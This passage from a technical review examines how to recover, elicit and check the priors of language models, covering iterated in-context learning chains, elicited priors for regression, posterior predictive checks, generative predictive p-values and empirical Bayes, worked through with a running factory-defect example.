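Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each quantity with GPT-4. They set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 1 so that the model sampled from its own word probabilities. They estimated that the chains for lifespans settled after two steps and those for film takings after eleven.

In one experiment on causal judgment, Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 that a gene was active in a certain number of 16 DNA fragments without a particular protein and in a certain number of 16 fragments with it. GPT-4 then estimated how strongly the protein and the background causes affected the gene. Zhu and Griffiths used these estimates to simulate the next set of fragments. They later collected separate judgments from GPT-4, based on samples of 8, 16 and 32 fragments, and tested which prior best predicted them.

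For proteins that activate a gene, predictions from the recovered prior had a typical error of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 for a uniform prior and 0.25 for a prior that favours a few strong causes. For proteins that suppress a gene, the recovered prior had a slightly larger error than the uniform prior, 0.27 against 0.26, although its predictions correlated better with GPT-4's answers. This kind of test is useful because it checks a recovered prior against behaviour that was not used to recover it. But the gain over a uniform prior was small and the remaining errors were large, so the prior explains only a little of what GPT-4 did.

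Zhu and Griffiths compared GPT-4's priors for everyday quantities with those that earlier researchers had recovered from people. The most common values matched for all six quantities, including lifespans, film takings and cake baking times. The largest difference was for the reigns of pharaohs, where GPT-4's predictions were shorter and more realistic than people's.

These comparisons are weak evidence about calibration. The human results were available only as published graphs, so Zhu and Griffiths compared the distributions by eye. Also, a prior that resembles people's is accurate only where people's priors are accurate, and the pharaoh example shows that they sometimes aren't. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had already collected real frequencies for all six quantities, so comparing the model's priors directly with those frequencies would have needed no new data.

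Even if a model answered the lifespan prompts perfectly, its chain would slightly overstate how long men live. The method assumes that one meets a man at a random moment of his life, but the prompt is about "a random T-year-old man". The right answer therefore comes from a life table, which shows how long men who reach a given age go on to live. A chain of answers sampled from that table would settle on a distribution that weights each lifespan by its length. With Griffiths and Tenenbaum's figures, the mean would be 78.4 years instead of 75, and a tester could mistake this difference for a miscalibrated prior.

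Zhu and Griffiths also used the method for events that have no frequencies. When they asked GPT-4 directly when superhuman AI would arrive, it mostly returned apologies and gave broad ranges. They therefore gave it a year in which AI reached human level, asked when AI would surpass humans in all areas, and drew the year for the next prompt at random between 2024 and the answer. The median was 2042. Similar chains gave 2045 for zero carbon emissions, given a year for fully renewable energy, and 2050 for a Mars colony, given a year for a Moon colony.

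These dates are hard to interpret as beliefs about when the events will happen. If a model had no estimate of when AI will reach human level but always dated superhuman AI nine and a half years after that, its chain would also settle on a distribution with a median of 2042. The dates could therefore reflect an estimate of the interval between the two events, combined with the assumption that the earlier event is equally likely at any time between 2024 and the later one.

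### When a chain does not recover a prior

Zhu and Griffiths got a strange result when they tested GPT-4 on coin flips. They told it how many of ten flips had landed heads, asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 flips, and used the answer to simulate the next ten. As they repeated this, the predictions drifted towards 0 or 100 heads, as if GPT-4's prior were that most coins almost always land heads or almost always land tails.

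Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer another explanation. Suppose the model has no prior and simply repeats the observed frequency, so that it predicts 30 heads in 100 after seeing 3 in 10. The next ten flips might include 2 heads or 4, and the chain continues from there. If it ever reaches 0 or 10 heads, it stays there, because the model then predicts 0 or 100 heads and every later flip comes up the same. Every chain eventually gets stuck at one of these extremes, so the procedure itself creates what looks like a prior with two peaks, which Cui and Yu call a "false prior".

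They propose checking whether the result depends on the starting point. If the model samples from a posterior, the chain should settle on the same distribution wherever it starts. If the model repeats frequencies, the average number of heads never changes. Chains that start with 3 heads in 10 then end at all heads 30% of the time, and chains that start with 7 do so 70% of the time.

Cui and Yu ran this check on six models, and the coin results differed widely between models. GPT-4o-mini behaved almost exactly like the model that repeats frequencies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled on a hump around 50% from every starting point, and Llama-3.1-70B settled on mostly low values. GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads, so it could get stuck only at all heads, and it nearly always ended there. Cui and Yu showed that the two peaks Zhu and Griffiths found with GPT-4 could be an artefact,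 but they did not test the same version of GPT-4, so they could not confirm it.

The lifespan chains passed the check for every model. Cui and Yu conclude that the models were sampling in that task, but a model that never samples can also pass. Suppose the factory learner always reports its posterior mean instead of a random draw. The starting point stops affecting its chains just as quickly, and they settle around 50%, the correct centre of its prior. But the recovered distribution has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, compared with 22 for its actual prior, Beta(2,2), so the chain makes the learner look more confident than it is.

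For lifespans the error would be larger. A Bayesian with Griffiths and Tenenbaum's prior who always answered with the median would never predict a lifespan below 71, whatever the man's age, so the chain would contain no deaths before 71, although the prior gives them a probability of about 40%. Asking the same question many times is a simple extra check on whether a learner is sampling. If the factory learner has just seen ten clean parts, 90% of its answers should fall between 2.8% and 31.6%. If it answers 14% every time, it is not sampling, and the chain's spread is weak evidence about its prior.

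Convergence is also weak evidence because a chain can converge even when the model's answers are inconsistent. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, built chains that describe an object, such as a cat, by its age, breed, coat and hours of sleep. At each step, the model picks a new value for one of these properties given all the others. They point out that if every possible answer has some probability, the chain settles on the same distribution wherever it starts, even when no joint distribution could produce the model's answers. The distribution is then a compromise between those inconsistent answers.

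They also tested whether Llama-3.1-8B can sample from a distribution described in the prompt. Asked for whole numbers spread evenly from 0 to 99, the model gave some numbers far too often when it produced one at a time. When it produced a long list, the overall frequencies improved, but each number depended on the previous ones. A chain that repeatedly replaced individual numbers reduced both problems. But the version trained to follow instructions was biased, and so were its chains. Iterated in-context learning relies on samples from instruction-trained models, so this kind of bias can distort the priors it recovers.

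### Asking the model to state its prior

A tester can avoid the chain by asking the model for a probability distribution and scoring it against real data. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross et al., 2025) does this for 178 statistics about American health, jobs and company finances. A typical question asks for the average weight of adults who have diabetes and whose blood mercury lies within a certain range. Because a computer chose the conditions at random, few of the answers are likely to appear in a model's training data. The model answers by choosing a normal, log-normal or beta distribution and setting its parameters.

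The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than a statistician who starts from a nearly flat prior and sees a few real cases, such as five patients or five job postings. In the last two columns, both sides see the same real cases and differ only in whether they start from the model's prior or the nearly flat one.

| Subject | Prior beats 5 cases | Prior beats 30 cases | Prior helps with 5 cases | Prior helps with 30 cases |
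|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 37.0% | 8.7% | 71.4% | 70.5% |
| Company finances | 50.8% | 50.8% | 69.6% | 81.6% |
| Health | 74.3% | 37.8% | 70.4% | 50.4% |

Renda and colleagues judge the models' priors to be worth about five real cases. When combined with data, the priors usually did better than a flat prior, although a flat prior is easy to beat. They did less well when the score took their stated uncertainty into account. Under a proper scoring rule for whole distributions, o4-mini's loss was 2.4 times the five-case statistician's for jobs, 1.2 times for health, and about the same for company finances.

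All the models tended to overestimate. More than a quarter of the true values fell in the lowest quarter of the models' priors, where a calibrated prior should contain a quarter of them. Greater confidence was associated with greater accuracy for health, but not reliably for the other subjects. Changing the temperature, the instructions or the way of asking for a distribution made little difference.

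The choice of questions affects these results too. Renda and colleagues kept a condition only if it changed the average noticeably. Many combinations of conditions in ordinary life barely change the average, so a model that assumed this might be well calibrated for statistics in general but too confident on this selected set.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for an estimate and a 95% interval on each of 400 questions about personality, health and jobs. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reaching 9.5%. More reasoning made no consistent difference.

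Part of this overconfidence may come from the wording. In their example question, Hobor and colleagues ask for a percentage with "a 95% confidence interval", which in a survey report covers only the random error from sampling people. A model that gives the narrow interval such a report would print is not answering the question the testers meant to ask. Renda and colleagues asked explicitly for uncertainty about the true average. For health and jobs, their best models had more than 80% of the true values within two standard deviations, compared with 95% for a calibrated normal distribution. Those models were still overconfident, but much less so, despite being older. The questions also differed in other ways, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

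Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, a method that needs no assumptions about the shape of the model's errors. For some questions with known answers, they measured each error as a multiple of the stated interval's width and found the multiple that would have covered 95% of the answers. They then applied that multiple to the remaining questions. The corrected intervals typically extended between two and five times the original width on each side of the estimate. This restores coverage for similar questions but, like any correction of the output, does not change the underlying prior.

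One of their results resembles the factory example more closely. The models greatly underestimated how common health conditions and habits are. On questions from a US health survey that asked for percentages, their median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. Their estimates were closer to the truth than a guess of 50% for 97.5% of the rare conditions (those below 20%), but for only 57.8% of the common ones (those above 50%).

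A model's stated uncertainty can also differ from the uncertainty in its word probabilities. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked models for orders of magnitude, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10^13). On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer 65% of the time. Asking for more confidence hardly widened the intervals. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals contained the answer 63% of the time, and its 99% intervals 64%. But when Epstein and colleagues instead used the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini gave to each possible exponent, the resulting 90% and 99% sets contained the answer 85% and 90% of the time.

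They suggest that a model considers only part of its full distribution each time it answers and treats that part as the whole. This would explain why coverage stops rising, since no interval can be wider than the part considered. This is still a hypothesis, and the models were small. The measurement matters more here, because someone who judged GPT-4o-mini's prior by its stated intervals would have concluded that it was far more overconfident than the model's own probabilities were.

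Forecasting contests measure AI systems' posteriors rather than their priors, because the systems can look up recent news before they answer. Ben Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the difference was 20 points. A system with a poor prior can still forecast well if it finds enough evidence, as the factory learner does after a thousand parts. There was less evidence to find for Hobor and colleagues' questions, because most of the statistics they asked for had never been published. In a small trial, letting models search the web made their estimates worse overall.

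### What the stated priors are based on

In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) examined priors for regression, which predicts an outcome such as a house price from a weighted sum of features such as floor area and age. A language model takes the feature names and outputs a prior for each weight. The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for most of the work and Claude Opus 4.7, a larger model, for the rest.

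The model may have memorized the test data, since many standard datasets appear in tutorials along with their results. Zou and Liu therefore collected 1,434 house sales recorded in New York City in May and June 2026, after the model's training data ended. When there were only 20 sales to learn from, using the Gemini model's prior gave 5.8% lower prediction error than the best conventional method. The advantage had disappeared by 100 sales. Gemini could not have memorized these sales, but it could have learned from its training data what usually makes houses expensive.

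When Zou and Liu replaced the feature names with labels such as "feature_1", Claude returned the same uninformative prior every time, and Gemini gave means at or near zero. When they attached the descriptions of the New York data to the wrong columns, Gemini's prior followed the descriptions. In three problems based on physical and economic formulas, Gemini's means had the right sign for every feature that affected the outcome and were zero for every feature that didn't, but their sizes were inaccurate. Its priors therefore reflected knowledge of which features affect an outcome, but much less knowledge of how strongly.

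A large part of the error arose because the models' answers tended to reflect how price varies with each feature on its own. Houses with more rooms also tend to have more floor area, so a regression that includes both needs a prior for how much an extra room adds to the price of a house of the same size. An accurate answer about rooms alone can therefore be a poor prior for the regression.

Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one, because the errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings of the prompt and the two companies' models. Treating the 20 answers as independent produced an inaccurate prior with too little uncertainty. The stated 95% intervals did not reliably show when this had happened, since they contained anywhere from 10% to 100% of the true weights.

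Zou and Liu then chose 18 further problems by a fixed rule, without looking at the results. With 20 data points, the model's prior clearly improved predictions on six problems, made little difference on eight, and raised the error by 9% to 57% on four. Two of those four were artificial datasets whose descriptions were unrelated to how the data were generated. No single verdict on the model's prior would fit all 18 problems, and a user with a new problem would not know in advance whether the prior would help, hurt or make little difference.

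### Does the model use the prior it states?

A language model's stated prior could be well calibrated even if the model doesn't use it when making predictions. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) tested for this with medical datasets in *AutoElicit*. To get the stated prior, they prompted the model for a mean and standard deviation for each regression weight, using 100 rewordings of the task, and combined the answers.

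To find the prior the model used, the researchers told the model to behave like a linear model and predict outcomes for 25 made-up patients, without showing it any real examples. They fitted a regression to the 25 predictions, which gave one set of weights, and repeated the process many times to get a distribution of weights. They then compared the two priors with a statistic that ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the statistic was between 0.15 for thyroid disease and 0.39 for urinary infections.

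The weights behind the predictions were often centred near zero, so the model made little use of relationships that it could describe when asked. Capstick and colleagues think the stated prior contains real knowledge that the model failed to apply. The stated priors were useful in their study of infections in people with dementia, where a regression that started from one reached its best accuracy with about 15 labelled cases, 220 days earlier than it otherwise would have.

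They also gave GPT-3.5-turbo 25 real examples and compared its new predictions with those Bayes' theorem implies from the prior they had extracted. The model kept behaving enough like a linear model for a fair comparison only for diabetes and heart disease. Its predictions agreed with Bayes' theorem for diabetes but not for heart disease.

GPT-3.5-turbo is an old and weak model, and imitating a regression by hand is an odd task, so newer models may be more consistent. But the gap between a model's stated prior and its predictions matters for checking calibration. Suppose a language model states Beta(1,9) as its prior for the factories' defect rates, then predicts a 14% defect rate after ten clean parts. Even if this prior matched the real frequencies, the prediction would be nearly three times too high, because updating the prior on ten clean parts gives 5%.

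## Checking the model's predictions after it has seen data

People mostly rely on a model's predictions after it has seen some data, when a poor prior may no longer matter. A posterior predictive check tests these predictions by fitting the model to the data, simulating new datasets from the fitted model, and checking whether the real data resemble the simulated ones.

### How the check works

Irwin Guttman proposed the idea in 1967, and Rubin gave it a formal Bayesian definition in 1984. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, developed it into a general method. They ask what data would appear if someone repeated today's experiment tomorrow with the same unknown θ. The tester follows these steps:

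1. Draw a value of θ from the posterior.
2. Simulate a dataset from that θ, of the same size as the real one.
3. Calculate a chosen statistic T, such as the number of defects, for both datasets.
4. Repeat many times and record how often the simulated value is at least as large as the real one.

The resulting share is the posterior predictive p-value:

p = P(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y),

where y is the real dataset and y_rep a simulated one. A value near 0 or 1 means that the real data are extreme by the fitted model's own standards.

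Box's prior predictive check draws θ from the prior instead of the posterior. The user's guide for the statistical software Stan treats prior and posterior predictive checks as cases of one general check, which differ only in how much data the model has already used. But according to Gelman and colleagues, Box's check treats the prior as a true "population distribution", while their posterior check treats it as "an outmoded first guess".

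They illustrate this with 100 measurements that have a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, which the prior spreads evenly between −100,000 and 100,000. The measurements average 5.1, and the largest is 8.1. Under this prior, the largest measurement would almost never be as small as 8.1, so the model fails the prior check. After fitting, the model puts the mean close to 5.1, and about 15% of simulated datasets have a largest value above 8.1, so the model passes the posterior check.

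The factory learner also passes. After ten clean parts, its posterior is Beta(2,12), and the probability that the next ten are all clean is

12/14 × 13/15 × … × 21/23 = (12 × 13)/(22 × 23) = 31%.

The prior gave a clean batch a probability of only 3.8%, but a clean batch is unsurprising under the posterior. No batch of ten could make this learner fail the check. Whatever the number of defects observed, at least 31% of batches simulated from the resulting posterior have that many or fewer, and at least 31% have that many or more.

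The 31% is still far too low. Among factories whose first ten parts are all clean, the next ten are all clean 66% of the time. As with the prior check, discovering this error takes several such factories. Out of twenty, about 13 would typically produce a second clean batch, but the learner's probability for 13 or more is only 0.2%.

### Using the same data twice

The single batch passed partly because the learner had already adjusted to it. Bayarri and Berger (2000), in *P Values for Composite Null Models*, show how lenient this can make the check. Under the model in their example, measurements vary around zero by an unknown amount, and the test statistic is the distance of the average from zero. With four measurements, the p-value never falls below 0.12, however large that distance is.

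Suppose all four measurements are very close to 100. The model's centre is fixed at zero, so fitting these data raises its estimate of the standard deviation to about 100. Its predictions for the average of four measurements then have a standard deviation of about 50. With predictions this wide, an average of 100 no longer looks very unusual, even though it should have shown that the model was wrong.

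In the factory example, using the data twice hides part of the problem. In Box's check, the learner's prior predicted that about 4 batches in a hundred would be clean, when about 47 were. If the tester first updates the learner on each batch and then simulates a new batch from the same factory, about 20 in a hundred simulated batches are clean. The learner still clearly fails, but the gap is smaller.

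Bayarri and Berger propose removing the test statistic's contribution from the posterior before simulating. In their example, this gives the same result as the standard t-test, and the p-value falls towards zero as the evidence against the model grows. The method requires calculating the probability of the statistic under every value of θ, which can be hard. Other statisticians disagreed about whether the method was needed or went far enough. According to the abstract of Bayarri and Berger's *Rejoinder* (2000), Michael Evans argued that only splitting the data avoids using them twice, while Hal Stern took the opposite view of what counts as double use.

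### Holding data back

Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, fit a model to one part of the data, simulate from the fitted model, and compare the simulations with the rest of the data. They prove that the resulting p-values are calibrated for a broad class of statistics when there are enough data. Calibrated here means that the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the model is correct, so a tester who rejects models with p-values below 5% will reject a correct one 5% of the time.

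One of the paper's examples fits a bell curve with a known width to data from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values, and uses the average as the test statistic. The ordinary check compares the average of the data with a fitted curve centred almost exactly on that average, so its p-value tends to 0.5 whether or not the model is right. When part of the data is held out, the averages of the two parts differ widely, and the chance of rejecting the model approaches 100% as the data grow. Rescaling the ordinary p-values so that they are evenly spread doesn't help, because they contain no information about the misfit.

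Another of their examples has a faulty prior. A regression estimates 100 weights from 50 observations, and the prior variance controls how large the weights can be. When Moran and colleagues made the variance too large, the regression fitted noise and estimated the weights badly. The ordinary p-values stayed near 0.5, but the held-out check rejected the model. Box's prior check also rejected it, but only at larger variances.

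Splitting the data leaves less for fitting the model and less for testing it, and the result depends on how the tester happened to divide the data. Some statistics also can only be computed from all the observations together.

In *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, Gelman (2013) defends the original check. He wants it to find systematic differences between the data and the fitted model's predictions, not to reject false models as often as possible, because he thinks all models are false. Suppose the prior for θ is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 100, and one measurement with a standard deviation of 1 is 500. That is five standard deviations from what the prior predicts, yet the posterior p-value is 0.486. Gelman considers this the right answer because the posterior puts θ at 499.95, which is a good estimate. Changing the prior's standard deviation to anything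 from 50 to 5,000 would hardly change that estimate.

This is a good defence for someone who needs an estimate of that particular θ. But Gelman says the misfit would matter to someone interested in the prior itself, which includes anyone asking whether a prior is calibrated. If the next problem has a new θ and only a very noisy measurement of it, the same prior could make the estimate badly wrong.

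Gelman, Meng and Stern also argue that people can discard a model without having a replacement. They write that a consumer can refuse to buy a defective product even if it is the only one on sale, and that a consumer who buys it anyway will want to know about the defects.

### The generative predictive p-value

All these checks require the tester to draw explanations from a posterior, but a language model doesn't supply one explicitly. In *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024) replace each explanation with a long dataset that the model generates. This works for the same reason that Aswadi, Ma and Wei could recover a network's posterior from its long continuations.

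The tester starts with some real examples of a task, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, and sets other real examples aside. The procedure is as follows:

1. Put the real examples in the prompt and let the model generate more, adding each new one to the prompt before generating the next.
2. With this completed dataset in the prompt, have the model generate a separate set of examples, called a replicate.
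3. Calculate the model's average log loss per token on the replicate and on the held-out real examples, with the completed dataset still in the prompt.
4. Repeat, and record how often the replicate's loss is at least as high as that of the real examples.

The recorded share is the generative predictive p-value. A low value means the model nearly always predicts real examples less well than those it generated, which suggests it is unsuitable for the task. In a faster version, the tester skips the first step and uses only the real examples in the prompt.

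Jesson and colleagues prove that the full version would give exactly the posterior predictive p-value for held-out data if the generated dataset could be infinitely long. The proof assumes that the model behaves at least approximately as if its examples were exchangeable, so that the explanations exist by de Finetti's theorem. (Kim and colleagues note that the martingale property is enough for some hidden explanation to exist.) Different explanations must also imply different distributions of data, because otherwise they could not be distinguished even with infinite data. The log-likelihood must have a finite average under the prior. There are also two technical conditions. The data and the explanations must form complete, separable metric spaces, and the probability of any event must be a measurable function of the explanation.

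Real completions are finite, and Jesson and colleagues leave the size of the resulting error to future work. Exchangeability is also doubtful for language models, because Falck, Wang and Holmes found drift when models continued their own output. A shorter completion limits the drift but determines an explanation less precisely, so a tester can't easily avoid both problems.

Gelman describes a related danger in filling in missing data from the model. If a tester fills in 990 of 1,000 observations this way, a check on all 1,000 will almost never fail, because it mostly compares the model with itself. The generative p-value avoids the worst of this problem by using real held-out examples, but it still compares them with a standard based partly on the model's own output.

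The full and fast versions test different things. Jesson and colleagues compare two models that both predict a number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the first, results fall within about 0.01 of a fixed answer, but that answer is very uncertain. In the second, the average is certain and individual results vary around it. If the real number is 0.5, the fast version gives both models a p-value of 62%. The full version gives the second model 62% but the first less than 1%, because nearly all the possible answers under the first model are far from 0.5.

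They count this in favour of the full version, since the first model cannot yet identify the task. But it is a drawback when judging a prior. Suppose the precise answers to many such tasks follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first model's prior is then perfectly calibrated, yet its average p-value is still below 1%. A low value from the full version can therefore mean either that the prior is wrong or that the prompt contains too few examples.

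### What the experiments found

Jesson and colleagues tested whether the p-value could identify tasks that a model can't do. For numerical data, they trained a small network with the Llama-2 architecture on 8,000 datasets of 2,000 points each, drawn from random cubic curves and random neural networks. They then tested it on 200 new datasets of the same kind and 200 unfamiliar ones from a Gaussian process, which produced wigglier curves. Each prompt held 2 to 200 real points, and the network generated 200 more. They repeated this 40 times for each dataset. Both versions of the p-value separated familiar from unfamiliar datasets better than chance at every threshold they tried, from 1% to 50%.

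The image experiment used a similar network, trained on pictures of house numbers shrunk to 8 by 8 grey pixels and tested on other house numbers, handwritten digits and photographs of objects. The prompt contained complete images, and the network had to fill in the missing half of another. The p-value correctly classified more than two thirds of the cases as familiar or unfamiliar, but labelling every case unfamiliar would have been right two thirds of the time, because two of the three image collections were unfamiliar. In both experiments the p-value acts much like a monitor for distribution shift.

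The language experiment used Meta's 2023 model Llama-2 7B. The model could tell positive film reviews from negative ones and sort news stories into four topics. It did barely better than guessing at judging whether two medical questions meant the same thing, or whether one sentence followed from another. The prompts held 4 to 64 real examples, and the model generated only 10 more. The full version of the p-value was right more than half the time at every threshold. The fast version was too, except with few examples and a very low threshold.

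The fast version had better precision (the share of warnings that are correct), so it less often rejected a task the model could do. The full version had better recall (the share of impossible tasks that trigger a warning), so it less often approved a task the model couldn't do. With a threshold of 5%, the full version was generally the most accurate. On numerical data, the full version's p-values were lower when the network's errors were larger, which could help a user decide whether to supply more examples before relying on an answer.

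These results did not fully hold for Gemma-2 9B, a model Google released in 2024. With this model, the full version gave many false warnings at every threshold, and the fast version was much more effective. A user with a new model would have to test both versions on tasks whose difficulty is already known to find out which one works.

Another weakness of the language results is that both tasks Llama-2 could do involve a single text, while both tasks it couldn't do involve a pair. The p-value also averages the loss over every token in an example, including the question, even though the answer may be a single word. It could therefore reflect how unusual pairs of medical questions are as text, rather than the model's inability to compare them. Ruling this out would require a larger and more varied set of tasks.

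Both models are far weaker than those of 2026, so the tasks they failed are now mainly of historical interest, but the procedure applies to any model that can generate examples and output their probabilities. More recent work uses predictive checks on statistical models that language models write as code. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) combines these checks with simulation-based calibration to detect faulty programs automatically and guide their repair. The usual standard for software, that it runs and passes its tests, is not enough here because a statistical program can run without errors and return plausible numbers from a model that does not fit the data at all.

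### What a failure can mean

A model can fail a predictive check because its prior or likelihood is wrong, or because it computes the posterior badly. Varying the amount of data helps distinguish these causes. The table shows the probability that a factory's next ten parts are all clean, given different numbers of clean parts so far. One learner has the wrong prior but computes the posterior exactly. The other has the right prior but counts every part three times.

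| Clean parts seen | Actual frequency | Prior Beta(2,2), exact arithmetic | Prior Beta(1,9), triple counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 4% | 47% |
| 10 | 66% | 31% | 80% |
| 100 | 92% | 83% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 99.7% |

The wrong prior harms predictions most before the model has seen any data, and its effect then fades. The counting bug has no effect at first because there is nothing to count. Its effect appears with the first few parts and fades later.

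An error in the likelihood may not fade with more data. Suppose defects come in runs because each part has a 50% chance of copying the condition of the part before it and is otherwise independent of it. If the long-run defect rate is 10%, then 57% of batches of ten will have no defects. A learner that assumes parts are independent will eventually estimate the 10% rate correctly, but even after a million parts it will still predict that only 35% of batches have no defects.

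These patterns are suggestive but not conclusive, because the effect of a prior that gives the truth zero probability also never fades, and faulty computation can produce almost any pattern. Simulation-based calibration can test the computation separately. *RefineStat* (2025), another system for statistical programs written by language models, runs posterior predictive checks and, instead of simulation-based calibration, checks whether the sampling algorithm has converged. It estimates how well a program predicts new data only if the program passes.

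Gelman, Meng and Stern suggest another way to tell whether a misfit comes from the prior or the likelihood when there is only one dataset. They measure the misfit twice, once using the θ that fits the data best and once using values of θ from the whole posterior. The prior mainly affects the second measurement, so if the second p-value is lower, the prior is the more likely cause. They tried this on deaths among insured people aged 35 to 64, with a model in which the death rate rises faster and faster with age. The p-values were 10% for the best fit and 6.3% for the posterior, which suggests a problem with the prior. For a study of infants' temperament, a model that treated all the infants as one group gave 2.4% for the best fit and 5.8% for the posterior, which suggests a problem with the likelihood. The differences are small, and Gelman, Meng and Stern say that the method needs further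 study.

The insurance data also show why it helps to look at the simulated datasets as well as the p-value. Most simulations had more deaths at the oldest ages than the real data. Gelman and colleagues think the insurer had probably turned away older people in poor health, so the death rate among its customers did not keep accelerating as the model assumed.

With a language model, the tester can vary the number of examples in the prompt. Llama-2's p-values stayed clearly lower for the tasks it couldn't do than for the others throughout the range from 4 to 64 examples. If the model's prior had been only slightly wrong, the added examples would soon have corrected it. The model may have had no explanation that fitted those tasks, or it may have failed to learn from the examples as Bayes' theorem requires, and the p-value does not distinguish between these two failures.

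A correct model can look miscalibrated on a single dataset. Gopal (2021), in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, considers a model in which θ follows a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and each measurement follows a bell curve around θ with the same standard deviation. Averaged over θ, the model predicts that half of all measurements fall below 0. If θ is really 0.5, which is quite likely under the model, about 31% will fall below 0, and taking more measurements won't bring that share closer to half. A calibration score on this one dataset would therefore show an error even though the model is correct. Gopal proposes using the calibration score as the statistic in a posterior predictive check, whose simulations show how much apparent miscalibration to expect from a correct model.

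### How a vague model can pass

A check on held-out data can fail to reject a model whose predictions are too spread out. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (Li and Huggins, 2022) gives a formula for how often such a check rejects a normal distribution with the wrong standard deviation when the test statistic is the mean. With a 5% threshold and plenty of data, the formula gives a rejection rate of 33% if the assumed standard deviation is half the true one. If it is twice the true one, the rate is about 1 in 11,000, far below the 5% for a correct model, and more data will not raise it.

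Li and Huggins therefore propose a second check that calculates a p-value for each of several separate portions of the data. A correct model's p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but a vague model's cluster in the middle because the real results are never extreme relative to its predictions. This clustering is evidence of misfit. They prove that the check will detect the misfit if there are enough data, but a check using a single split does better when data are scarce.

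In the factory, the extreme case is an inspector who ignores every part she has seen and always says the next batch is equally likely to contain any number of defects from 0 to 10. Like the uniform prior, her forecast passes Box's check on any single batch. But her forecast is the same after a hundred clean parts as before the first, so it can't help a buyer choose between factories.

Gopal recommends reporting the width of the simulated results, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, next to the p-value. For this inspector the range is always 0 to 10 defects. For a learner with the prior Beta(1,9) that has seen a hundred clean parts, it is 0 to 1. Both pass the check when the next batch is clean, but only the learner's prediction is narrow enough to be useful.

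Another solution is to require positive evidence of a good fit. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) applies this requirement to models of how people and language models behave in a game with repeated choices. It compares 2,000 simulated datasets with the real one on three statistics, including how often players switched their choice. A model counts as reproducing a statistic only if more than 97.5% of the simulated averages are within 0.05 of the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If fewer than 2.5% are that close, the model fails on that statistic. The result is undecided for percentages in between.

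If this rule were applied to the share of defective parts in a clean batch, it would give no verdict on the vague inspector, because only 9% of her simulated batches are close enough. It would accept the learner with the prior Beta(2,2) after a thousand clean parts, when 98% of its simulated batches are clean. Accepting this learner is reasonable for predicting the next batch from the same factory, where the prior now has little effect on its predictions. But at a new factory, the same learner would again expect half the parts to be defective.

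## Estimating the right prior from many similar tasks

A failed check shows that a prior is wrong but not what the right one would be. When there are many similar problems, statisticians can estimate the prior from the problems themselves. Herbert Robbins named this approach empirical Bayes in 1956.

Nobody observes the true θ in any of these problems, but the data vary from problem to problem in a way that depends on how the true values vary. If g(θ) is the distribution of true values across the problems, the share of problems with data x tends towards

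f(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) g(θ) dθ.

The statistician knows the likelihood p(x | θ) and can estimate the marginal density f from a histogram of the data, so only the prior g is unknown. *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes* (Efron, 2019) treats ordinary Bayesian statistics as the limiting case in which g is known exactly from infinitely many past problems.

### Recovering the factories' prior

Suppose an inspector takes ten parts from each of many factories and counts the defects. The counts have a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 1.64. If the defect rates follow some beta distribution Beta(a,b), with mean μ and a + b = s, then counts from batches of ten have

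mean = 10μ and variance = 10μ(1 − μ) × (s + 10)/(s + 1).

The method of moments sets these formulas equal to the observed values. The mean gives μ = 10%. If every factory had a defect rate of exactly 10%, chance alone would produce a variance of 0.9. The observed variance is 1.82 times that, and solving (s + 10)/(s + 1) = 1.82 gives s ≈ 10. Then a = μs = 1 and b = 9, so the calibrated prior is Beta(1,9).

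The standard error of s falls from about 4 with a hundred factories to about 1.2 with a thousand. Even an error of 4 has little effect here. An s of 6 or 14 instead of 10 would change the estimate after ten clean parts from 5% to 3.8% or 5.8%, while the learner's own prior gives 14%. With only ten factories, though, the observed variance can easily fall below 0.9, and the formula then has no sensible solution.

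The calculation also assumes a beta distribution. Without that assumption, batches of ten determine only the first ten moments of the prior, however many factories the inspector visits.

The learner's prior, Beta(2,2), implies counts with a mean of 5 and a variance of 7. Compared with the estimate, it is centred too high and is too weak, since it is equivalent to four imaginary parts when the factory data support ten. If a network has no written prior, a tester can let it generate batches from an empty input and calculate the mean and variance of their counts.

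We can also compare the two priors by their likelihoods. Each new batch typically multiplies the odds in favour of Beta(1,9) over Beta(2,2) by about 4.3, so ten batches typically multiply them by about two million.

### Robbins' formula

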